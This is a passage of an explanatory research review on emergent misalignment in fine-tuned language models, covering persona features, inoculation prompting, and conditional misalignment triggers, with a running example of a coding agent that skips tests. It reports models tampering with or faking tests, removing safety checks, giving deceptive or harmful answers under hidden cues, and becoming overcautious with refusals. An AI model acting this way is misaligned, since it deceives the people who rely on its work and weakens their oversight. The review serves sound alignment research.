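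One explanation is that training data serves as evidence about who is speaking. A language model first learns to predict a vast amount of human writing. Representing what sort of person the author is helps it do this, because someone who is reckless on one subject is often reckless on others. Fine-tuning on harmful answers then shifts the model's representation of the assistant towards a reckless character. The model uses that representation on every subject, so its answers change on all of them. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, calls this the inference account.

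The rival account is that narrow training has broad effects because it changes whichever weights reduce the error on the training task, and some of those weights also affect unrelated behaviour. This can happen even if the training data implies nothing about the assistant's character.

The inference account has a consequence for workarounds that a little arithmetic makes clearer. Suppose an assistant can only be careful or careless, and the training records are d₁ to dₙ. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is careless change as follows:

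log odds after = log odds before + Σᵢ log [ p(dᵢ | careless) / p(dᵢ | careful) ]

Suppose a careless assistant skips the tests in 30% of sessions and a careful one in 2%. Each session with skipped tests multiplies the odds of "careless" by 15, and each session with completed tests multiplies them by about 0.71. The evidence favors "careless" overall only if skips make up more than about 11% of the records. Client A's records, in which the agent always skips, would strongly favor "careless". A pool in which the tests are skipped in 5% of sessions would favor "careful", even though it would still teach the model to skip 5% of the time. If a record states the reason for the skip, careful and careless assistants would both have skipped, so the ratio is 1 and the record is not evidence about character.

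These percentages are invented, and no network carries out the sum exactly. But if the sketch is right, the broad change should depend on the proportion of bad examples, and it does. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared once 75% of the examples were insecure code, but 25% was enough with subtly wrong health advice. The broad change could also grow with the share of bad data if it were a by-product of optimisation, so this result alone can't settle which explanation is right.

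### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the change inside the model. They first showed that insecure code is only one of many triggers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and every set produced broad misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

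They then used a sparse autoencoder to compare the models' internal activity before and after this training. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-describes a model's activity as a combination of separate features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Theirs had 2.1 million features, and they trained it on text similar to GPT-4o's original training data.

1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on the test questions and measured how much the average activity of each feature had risen.
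2. They kept the 1,000 features with the most promising rises.
3. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activity to see whether that caused misalignment, and subtracted it in the fine-tuned models to see whether that removed it.
4. They read the texts that most strongly activated the ten features with the largest effects.

The strongest of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that ask a chatbot to play someone without rules. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. Its activity alone was enough to distinguish every misaligned model from every aligned one. Many of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

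The pattern of misbehaviour fits the inference account well, because different bad data brought out different bad characters. Training on cartoonishly wrong advice led to more satirical and absurd answers and more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction, while subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement. o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, also became misaligned when Wang and colleagues used RL to reward it for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so the model must already have been able to adopt the broader character easily. In a version of o3-mini without safety training, the written reasoning sometimes described a "bad boy" persona.

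*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of features in four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Adding a single feature caused misalignment in up to 62% of answers. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated the features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

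This shows that something like a character controls the behaviour, but not that training produces that character by treating the data as evidence. Undirected drift in the weights might produce the same features.

### Removing the persona during training

Nadaf tried to separate the accounts by looking for the character in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, before any harmful training. The model read the same response after two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful, so any difference in its activity came only from who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated domains, including code and medicine, and the differences largely shared one small set of directions, called a subspace. Most of this subspace lay outside the directions that encoded writing style or topic.

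Training on harmful data then made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf repeated the training but removed the persona subspace from the model's activity at every step, the rate was 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size instead gave a rate of 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, also produced misaligned answers, and the rate rose with the amount added, up to 45.4%.

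Removing the subspace also removed the behaviour that the training was meant to teach. The model no longer gave harmful answers in the training domain, and its score on that narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf concedes that the experiment doesn't show whether this removed a disposition to misbehave or the ability to portray a bad character at all. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because the narrow and broad scores are both based on the same alignment ratings. A company that wanted to keep a useful workaround without its side effects could not rely on this method until someone had tested it on training that isn't harmful.

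The timing of the removal also mattered. Removing the subspace from a model after its harmful training eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, and three attempts to edit the finished weights left it in place.

Nadaf's results also support the by-product account. Nadaf calculated how far the first step of training would shift the model from aligned answers towards misaligned ones on unrelated questions. Insecure code shifted it further than identical code with an educational framing, but the difference was only about 7% of the shift common to both. After adjusting for the size of the step, ordinary harmless chat shifted the model further than insecure code did. Most of the early shift therefore seems to come from fine-tuning itself, and only a small part from what the data imply about the speaker.

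These results come from one model of modest size, on which insecure code alone had a weak effect. Nadaf, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) removed the persona in the same way from models of two other sizes, using a different training method, and misalignment fell in both. However, they also found that pushing a model away from the persona during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%.

### Why the broad change is the easy one

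A model trained on harmful medical answers could in principle fit them by becoming harmful only about medicine. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) compared this narrow solution with the general one, in which the model becomes harmful more broadly. According to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the general solution is much easier to reach, judged by efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if a small change to the weights gives a good fit, and stable if small disturbances don't spoil it.

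Zhang and colleagues looked for a way around this. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate, the size of each training step, changed over time, to see whether any schedule would lead to the narrow solution. No schedule produced a model that learned the advice equally well and behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. In most of their experiments, models that learned the bad data more completely were also more misaligned.

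Zhao and colleagues used a penalty on changes elsewhere to contain the goblin habit. Such a penalty can force a narrower solution, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't include one. "Skip the tests" is a simpler rule than "skip the tests for clients with a release system", and nothing in training favors the more complicated rule unless the data contain cases that only that rule gets right.

The two accounts are compatible, even though efficiency seems to support the by-product account. If a model already has a representation of a reckless speaker, becoming generally reckless is an efficient way to fit reckless answers. This is the most plausible reading of the present evidence, though any fine-tuning also causes some drift unrelated to character.

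### Whether a tolerated workaround resembles insecure code

A model that supplies insecure code without warning harms the user and hides the harm. Client A's agent does neither when it skips tests that the release system will run anyway. If the inference account is right, this difference should matter a lot, because a harmless shortcut that everyone accepts is weak evidence about the character of whoever takes it. Most experiments so far have used data that a reader would recognise as malicious or incompetent, which few companies would knowingly train on.

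The objection is somewhat weaker when the record no longer includes the reason for skipping the tests. The record then shows an agent that changed the code, ran no tests and reported the job as finished. If the report mentions the skipped tests, the agent still appears candid. If it doesn't, the agent appears to have cut a corner and concealed it, which is closer to writing insecure code than Client A's engineers would like. An experiment comparing the two versions would be cheap and informative.

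The closest evidence comes from models that learned to cheat on harmless tasks. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (August 2025) fine-tuned models on short conversations in which the assistant exploits the way its work is scored. Many of the tasks had nothing to do with computers. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, report that the cheating carried over to new tasks, including more realistic tasks and tasks with more serious cheats, and that only some of the models became misaligned in other ways. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, this wider misalignment was weak or absent in Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, two open models from 2025.

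An appendix experiment by Wang and colleagues is even closer to the skipped test suite. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding answers that altered the unit tests, skipped them or hard-coded the expected results. They also examined a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to tamper with tests during RL and did so about 80% of the time by the end. Each had a comparison model without the cheating. All of these models scored 0% for misalignment on the questions used to test for emergent misalignment.

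Other tests did find a change. Both cheating models were more likely to give confident answers to questions that needed a tool they didn't have. They were also more likely to remove a safety check when it conflicted with another goal, such as making a system run faster. The cheating GPT-4o invented more facts about events after its training data ended, but the cheating o3-mini did not. The toxic persona feature was more active in the cheating GPT-4o than in its comparison model, though less active than in models trained on bad advice.

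This is the most worrying result for deployment lessons, because removing safety checks for efficiency closely resembles the broad disposition that Client A's records might teach. A company that tested only for villainous answers would have missed this behavior. The two cases still differ, because a model that tampers with tests is deceiving whoever relies on them, while Client A's agent deceives nobody.

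### Cheating without a change of character

Yudelson and Ivanov found much less spread. They trained Kimi K2.5, an open model from 2026, and GPT-OSS-120b, OpenAI's open model from 2025, purely by RL on coding tasks with scoring the models could exploit. They never told the models that exploits existed. Both learned to cheat in varied ways. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and on one set of tasks it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

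The cheating spread to new coding tasks, and less reliably to other kinds. The models' answers to the questions from Betley and colleagues showed essentially no sign of misalignment. Scores were also near zero on six further tests, which covered sabotage, disrupting a monitor and cooperating with malicious actors, except for one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. To try to provoke a change of character, the researchers added an instruction partway through training that described cheating as profoundly unsafe and forbade it. The models obeyed briefly and then went back to cheating, but still did not become misaligned elsewhere.

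Both models developed emergent misalignment when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on written examples, so resistance to it can't be the whole explanation. The researchers' best guess is that RL on varied tasks taught a collection of tricks, while a few repetitive cheats might have taught the model that it is a cheater. They admit that this is hard to distinguish from too little training. Anthropic researchers reported strong misalignment after RL on real coding tasks, but they had first trained the model on documents that described the exploits, and those documents might have already linked the exploits to a bad character.

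This result is mildly reassuring for a pipeline like Cursor's, because it also trains on reward and uses very varied tasks. A company that instead trains its model to imitate transcripts is in the situation that produced misalignment in both models.

Data from ordinary people also have milder effects than data a model has generated to be bad. When Wang and colleagues trained the standard GPT-4o on real vulnerable code and on poor human answers to maths questions, fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned, provided they stopped training before the model became incoherent. But when Zhang and colleagues trained on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site, using the most upvoted answers in one training set and the most downvoted in another, both sets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. Since even the upvoted answers caused some misalignment, a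 company can't treat every rise in misalignment after an update as proof that it trained on bad examples.

### How newer models respond

Schreiber and Goldstein replicated the insecure-code result on GPT-4o. The misalignment score rose by 13.4 points on their own benchmark of 240 unfinished sentences, which gives no hint of a harmful ending. They then ran the experiment twice on each of 12 open models, with secure code as the comparison. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B became clearly more misaligned both times. Larger models tended to be more affected, with a correlation of 0.67 between model size and effect size.

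A broader test came in November 2026. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets that earlier work had used to cause misalignment. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, on 3,202 test items, and left out any item from the same field as the training data. If a model showed a behaviour at rate r before training and r′ afterwards, its score is

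Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so that 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. A model that went from 50% to 70% would score 0.4. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 |
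| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

The two newest models, at the bottom, changed least, but this doesn't show that newer models are immune. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their lightweight training method had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B, whose unusual design let the method alter the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers. Gemma-4-31B barely changed in most respects but became much more deceptive. Its Δ for deception is large partly because of the formula. The models already gave deceptive answers 46% to 70% of the time before training, and a modest rise from there produces a large Δ. Ministral, at the top, also lost almost seven points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes.

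Training on insecure code, the original trigger, produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across the eight models on the eight questions from Betley and colleagues. But the same models gave more discriminatory answers (Δ = 0.18), so the eight questions can miss a real change.

Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship between model size and misalignment, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein found that insecure code had consistent effects only in models with more than 200 billion. The type of training data matters at least as much as size. Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 of Schreiber and Goldstein's models misaligned, whatever their size. Insecure code had a larger effect on DeepSeek-V3.1 than on any other model they tested, including GPT-4o. Both of these models are more than a year old.

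### Stopping early, and repairing the model afterwards

Betley and colleagues doubted that a company could avoid the broad change by stopping training once the model had learned the narrow lesson. That would work if the broad change came afterward, but in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, misalignment began to rise after about 40 training steps, while the model's skill at the coding task was still improving.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested the idea by saving their models at intervals during training, about 40 steps in all, and looking for the last saved version that was no more misaligned than a version trained on secure code. On average, it had already learned 93% of the task. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill. The other two kept 75% and 87%. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide saved versions of GPT-4o, so for that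 model they cut the learning rate to 3% of the usual value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

Early stopping failed with medical data. Misalignment appeared when the models had learned only 39% of the task on average, and in no run could stopping early prevent it while keeping 90% of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein think this is because reckless medical advice is already close to what their benchmark measures, such as indifference to people's safety, whereas insecure code is further away. If they are right, early stopping would help least where a client's workaround is closest to the trait that worries the company. It might well keep a habit of skipping tests from turning into advice to hire hitmen, but it would do little to keep the same habit from turning into missed backups.

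These experiments used a fixed dataset and had a clear end, but a product that updates its weights every few hours has neither. Small drifts from each update could add up without any single update seeming like a reason to stop.

A little further fine-tuning can appear to repair a misaligned model, but the repair may not last. Wang and colleagues took GPT-4o after its insecure-code training and fine-tuned it again on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5%. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reported in *An Emergent Mirage* that a similar recovery in their experiments depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. Once they had evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. This doesn't overturn Wang and colleagues' result,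 because the flaw was in data that Rao, Gong and colleagues had made themselves, but it does suggest that a small amount of bad training data may be enough to make a repaired model misaligned again.

### Good lessons spread too

Training on a small amount of good behavior might also shift a model's general character. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote realistic conversations to test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, in twelve fields. They then used reinforcement learning to train a model on a mix in which these conversations made up 5% and standard material made up the rest. They trained a comparison model on standard material alone, with the same amount of computing power. The paper also compares released models up to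 GPT-5.5.

The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and there were significant losses on three. In a stricter test, the added conversations were all about health, and the resulting model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, it behaved properly 40.0% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the comparison model. Its gain on the misalignment questions from Betley and colleagues was small enough that it could be due to chance.

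The reward had more effect than the subject of the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded beneficial traits, the model improved on seven of ten representative evaluations. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, it showed no significant improvement on any of the ten. This matters for training on users' reactions, because whether a programmer keeps an edit is much closer to a measure of helpfulness than to a measure of honesty or caution. A company that wanted training on its deployments to improve a model's general character would have to reward good character deliberately.

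The training also made the model somewhat more resistant to later harmful fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, its score on general alignment questions fell by 0.07, while a comparison model's score fell by 0.46. However, the comparison model had not been through any RL, so a large amount of ordinary RL might protect a model just as well.

The good lessons also made the model refuse more often. Its refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked whether refusals accounted for the gains by counting only questions that both models had answered, and the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. But it had become more cautious as well as more honest, even with ordinary requests, where users are likely to find the caution a nuisance.

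## What changes when the training data includes the reason

The training data in Betley and colleagues' insecure-code experiment did not explain the security holes, and Client A's records may likewise leave out the release system that makes skipping the tests acceptable. A company could try to fix this by adding the reason to every record before training. Several groups have tested what a stated reason changes, mostly with data far worse than records of skipped tests.

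### Insecure code for a security class

Betley and colleagues ran the simplest test as a control. They kept the insecure answers but rewrote the users' messages, with varied wording, so that each user asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate purpose, such as showing students examples of vulnerable code in a secure-coding course. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on the original data but not after training on this educational version. Because the answers were the same in both, the users' messages must have made the difference, as the inference account predicts.

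*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on the educational version still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without any explanation. In Client A's terms, the stated purpose seems to have blocked the broad disposition but left something close to the unconditional habit.

### How inoculation prompting works

Tan and colleagues see the security-class framing as one case of a general technique, which they call inoculation prompting. It works as follows.

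1. The developer identifies an unwanted behaviour in the training data.
2. The developer writes a short instruction that asks for this behaviour.
3. The instruction goes in front of the training examples, and the answers stay as they are.
4. Fine-tuning proceeds as usual.
5. Users get the trained model without the instruction.

Their clearest demonstration uses answers to school maths problems, rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both traits from this data and showed them on unrelated questions. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the trained model answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. When they used an instruction to capitalise instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals. On the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the model trained with the Spanish instruction gave capitalised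 English answers 75% of the time under one ordinary prompt and 35% under another, although it had never seen a capitalised English answer in training.

The proposed mechanism is that an instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model less. In imitation training, the loss on a record is −log p, where p is the probability the model already gives to the recorded action. Suppose the recorded action is skipping the tests, and let z be the model's score for skipping relative to running them, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of the loss with respect to z is −(1 − p), so training pushes harder towards an action the lower the probability the model gave it. If a model would skip the tests 2% of the time with no reason in its prompt and 90% of the time with one, a record without the reason pushes towards skipping with a strength of 0.98, and a record with the reason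 with a strength of 0.10. These percentages are invented, but they show how a good explanation can remove most of the pressure on the weights.

If this is right, only instructions that the model connects with the behaviour should help, and the results mostly fit. A prompt describing a coding assistant whose code often has subtle errors kept training on insecure code from causing broad misalignment, while a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention errors did not. Tan and colleagues also taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German as "Alice" and in Spanish as "Bob", and then trained it on German answers only. When "You are a helpful assistant" preceded these answers, the model started answering in German as Bob too, but when "You are Alice" preceded them, it kept answering in Spanish as Bob. The Alice prompt did not protect a model that had never learned who Alice was. In a similar experiment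 with capital letters, an Alice prompt worked less well, so associations taught this recently may be unreliable.

For Client A, the wording of the reason therefore matters. Any model that understands software releases can see why the test suite was skipped if the reason is "The release system runs the full test suite on every change." An internal label such as "Pipeline 7 applies" helps only if the model already knows what Pipeline 7 does.

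### Milder habits

In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried the technique on faults closer to a skipped check. They trained Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that just returned the value the visible test expected. The instruction asked for code that would pass the given test and fail on other inputs. Models trained this way cheated less and solved more problems correctly than models trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model did better than before training, even though every example was a cheat. It could still learn correct syntax and how to follow a request from these examples.

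Developers can choose an instruction in advance by measuring how strongly it brings out the behaviour in the untrained model. Across four settings, the correlation between this measure and the protection the instruction gave ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. However, the protection can depend heavily on wording. In a task where the model learned to agree with users' sums, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the effect. In preliminary experiments, the protection also seemed weaker after more training steps, which matters for a product that is trained continually. Developers must also know about the unwanted behaviour before they can write an instruction for it.

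### Writing the reason into Client A's records

For Client A, the company would add a line to the prompt of each session in which agents skipped the tests, explaining that the release system will run them. This line is true, whereas the laboratory experiments mostly used instructions to misbehave. It also stays in Client A's prompt after training, because the company wants the agent to keep skipping the tests there. Researchers who use inoculation prompting hope that the behaviour disappears when they remove the instruction. With a legitimate workaround, the company wants the agent to use it when the prompt gives the reason and not otherwise.

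The line should name the skipped tests as well as the circumstances that excuse them. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before insecure code. This almost eliminated broad misalignment, but the model still wrote insecure code without the prompt. They suggest this is because the prompt targeted general malice, not the coding fault. Wichers and colleagues named the specific fault, and it became rarer. The two sets of experiments differ in many other ways, so this is only an inference, but a vague note that Client A is relaxed about procedure might protect the model's character and still leave it with a habit of skipping tests.

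An experiment by Tan and colleagues also resembles a pool of records in which only some clients need an explanation. Half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish half carried an instruction to speak Spanish. A model trained without the instruction used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%, while the model trained with it reliably answered in French. By analogy, if every session in which an agent skips its tests states the reason, and agents run their tests in the other sessions, a model should run the tests by default.

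### When the reason becomes a trigger

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) returned to the educational data and also tested the standard questions wrapped in a message about preparing class materials, with a note that the request was for legitimate purposes only. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational data gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned with the class wrapper. When asked about gender roles, one replied that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the wrapper, so the wrapper alone was not responsible.

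Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, meaning misalignment that ordinary tests miss and that appears when a prompt resembles the training data. The misaligned behaviour includes harmful advice, extreme views and deception on subjects unrelated to the training. Tan and colleagues had already seen a trace of it when the sentence "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" drew some misaligned answers from models trained on the educational data, but not from the original model.

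This result qualifies the control experiment's finding but doesn't overturn it. In GPT-4o, the model Betley and colleagues first used, the class wrapper produced misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time. A stated reason still prevented most of the misalignment in both models, but in GPT-4.1 it also became a cue for the misalignment that remained.

### Why mixing in good data can hide the problem

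The same study tested two common remedies for bad training data: diluting it with good data and training on good data afterwards. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions and to questions with a cue from the training data.

| Training data | Model | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code requested for a class | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |
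| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |

In the recipe data, every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. After training, GPT-4o answered ordinary questions normally and did as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness. But when the researchers gave a question a sea setting, by asking about boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The cue had widened beyond cooking, because a question about making money in the maritime industry also produced misaligned answers.

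For the mixes of insecure code and chat, the cue was a system prompt asking the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The prompt has no harmful content, but it resembles the coding part of the data. Without the cue, GPT-4o seemed aligned even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. With the cue, the rate of misaligned answers was 25.0% when insecure code made up 90% of the data and 22.3% when it made up 20%, so this dilution made little difference. Some misalignment remained when the share was 5%.

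One likely reason is that the harmless chat added no secure code. It lowered the overall share of bad examples, but every example involving code was still insecure, so the data gave no evidence that the assistant ever writes code well. Similarly, none of the fish recipes were safe. In a pool of deployment records, bad behavior would usually match the context less consistently, because the pool would also contain coding sessions from clients whose agents ran their tests. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test a mix of secure and insecure code from otherwise similar requests, which would be much closer to a company's pool and might well leave a weaker trigger.

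Training on harmless chat after the insecure code worked better. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o's misalignment rate under the coding prompt was 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the prompt. The gap may be larger in practice. Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. Similarly, if a company tried to correct Client A's habit by training on polite conversations, the model could behave well in conversation but keep the old habit in the code editor.

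### Triggers with the opposite meaning

Experiments with inoculated models suggest that the meaning of a stated reason is often not enough for the company to predict where the behaviour will appear. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each example. The trained model also gave misaligned answers under some harmless prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original model nor a model trained on secure code gave such answers under these prompts.

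One experiment mixed 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, models trained on this data gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same formatting as the 90 examples. The researchers then trained models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, the persona almost never appeared without a system prompt. When the researchers put the inoculation prompt back, the persona appeared nearly 100% of the time, far more often than in models that had not been inoculated. It also appeared at substantial rates under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some runs never showed it and others showed it 90% of the time.

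A different inoculation prompt for the same data left a much narrower trigger that only very similar prompts set off. So how broad a trigger is depends on wording and on chance. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* reports something similar for its invented quarantine token. Negating the prompt that contained the token, or replacing the token with English synonyms, often still produced misaligned answers, but the strength of this effect varied widely between training runs.

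For a coding agent, the equivalent would be a client whose context file includes a warning that the release system does *not* run the tests. The warning shares most of its words with Client A's reason, but skipping the tests would do harm at this client.

### Training on the model's own work

These experiments mostly used answers that another model had written. A company that trains on its own deployments has two advantages. It uses its own model's sessions, which researchers call on-policy data, and those sessions often include the model's written reasoning.

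Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training models on confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, under an inoculation prompt that asked for them. After GPT-4.1 learned from its own wrong answers, it gave misaligned answers to general questions 11.6% of the time when shown the exact inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% after it learned from another model's answers. Prompts that were only similar to the inoculation prompt, or had the opposite meaning, no longer brought out any misaligned answers. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but it did not help Qwen3-32B.

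Reasoning had a larger effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers under the exact prompt 18.4% of the time after training on answers that Qwen3-32B had written without reasoning. When Qwen3-32B reasoned first and the training data included that reasoning, the rate was 3.1%. When the reasoning was removed from the same data, the rate was 6.3%, so including the reasoning text explains only part of the drop. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that reasoning works as a longer inoculation, because it explains in each example why the wrong answer was appropriate.

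This is encouraging for Client A. If an agent writes in its reasoning that it will leave the tests to the release system, nobody has to add the reason to the record later. But the agent can write this only if it knows about the release system. When a lead developer accepts an untested change without saying why, the agent's reasoning might not mention the tests, or might give a bad excuse for skipping them. Training on a bad excuse could be worse than training on none.

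Results may also differ under reinforcement learning. Anthropic found that inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its own RL training, and it has since used the technique on released models. Dubiński and colleagues note that this training was on-policy and included reasoning throughout, and that the behavior it inoculated against, reward hacking, is probably less tied to bad character than a Nazi persona is. They did not test conditional misalignment under full RL, so it is unclear how much of the trigger problem would remain in a pipeline like Cursor's.

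### Removing a behaviour or tying it to a cue

Tan and colleagues explain inoculation by saying that training has to change the model less, so the model never learns some of the unwanted behaviour. Another explanation is that the model learns the behaviour in full but ties it to the training prompt, so the behaviour disappears in tests only because the tests leave out the prompt.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that the usual experiment can't separate the two because it trains with one prompt and tests with another. A model can tie its new behaviour to any fixed training prompt, whatever the prompt means, and changing the prompt for the test will then make the behaviour look weaker. To measure this effect, they repeated seven published experiments and added two comparisons. One used irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about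 the planet Venus. The other replaced the inoculation prompt with many rephrasings, so that the model had no fixed wording to rely on.

In most setups, irrelevant prompts suppressed some of the learned traits, occasionally as strongly as real inoculation prompts. Ordinary prompt changes between training and testing had a similar effect. In the insecure-code setup, models trained under Qwen's default system prompt and tested under "You are a helpful assistant" showed clearly less emergent misalignment than models trained and tested under the same prompt. Rephrasing usually brought back the wanted trait, but in most setups it also brought back much of the unwanted one. For insecure code, it removed the benefit of inoculation entirely.

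Some of the evidence goes the other way. In the Spanish and capital-letters setup, irrelevant prompts suppressed nothing. Wichers and colleagues also found that unrelated instructions, such as an order not to write C#, protected against the fault far less than instructions describing it. Riché and Warncke themselves conclude that inoculation, when it works well, mainly acts on the unwanted trait, and that an unknown part of the measured effect comes from the change of prompt. They trained small models and ran each condition once, so their effect sizes are rough estimates.

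A direct check on inoculation is to put the prompt back after training. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B models inoculated against five kinds of bad advice. With no system prompt, 1.2% of answers were misaligned. With "You are a malicious, evil assistant" restored, 48.1% were, though that figure overstates what training left behind, because the prompt is itself an instruction to misbehave. The more useful finding is that other prompts produced more misaligned answers the closer they brought the model's internal state to its average state during inoculated training, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Similarity between the texts of the prompts gave only 0.67. When the trained behaviour was writing in capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 for internal state and −0.24 for text,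 so the wording was no guide. A company can't reliably spot the dangerous context files by reading them, but it might be able to rank them by running its own model on them and comparing internal states.

The evidence so far suggests that inoculation by fine-tuning mostly ties a behaviour to a cue. This still helps everyone whose prompt lacks the cue. It is also most of what a company could want for a legitimate workaround, since Client A's agents should skip the tests when the reason is present. However, the model may tie the behaviour to a cue other than the reason.

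Riché and Warncke also note that if a prompt already makes the model do exactly what the record shows, training changes little because there is almost nothing left to learn. They treat this as a flaw in experiments, because the model can appear to have learned selectively when it has not learned. For Client A it would be a good result. A model that already skips the tests when told about the release system can ignore that part of the session and learn from the rest. On this point, training would give the company nothing that a line in Client A's context file didn't already provide.

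### Repairs tried in 2026

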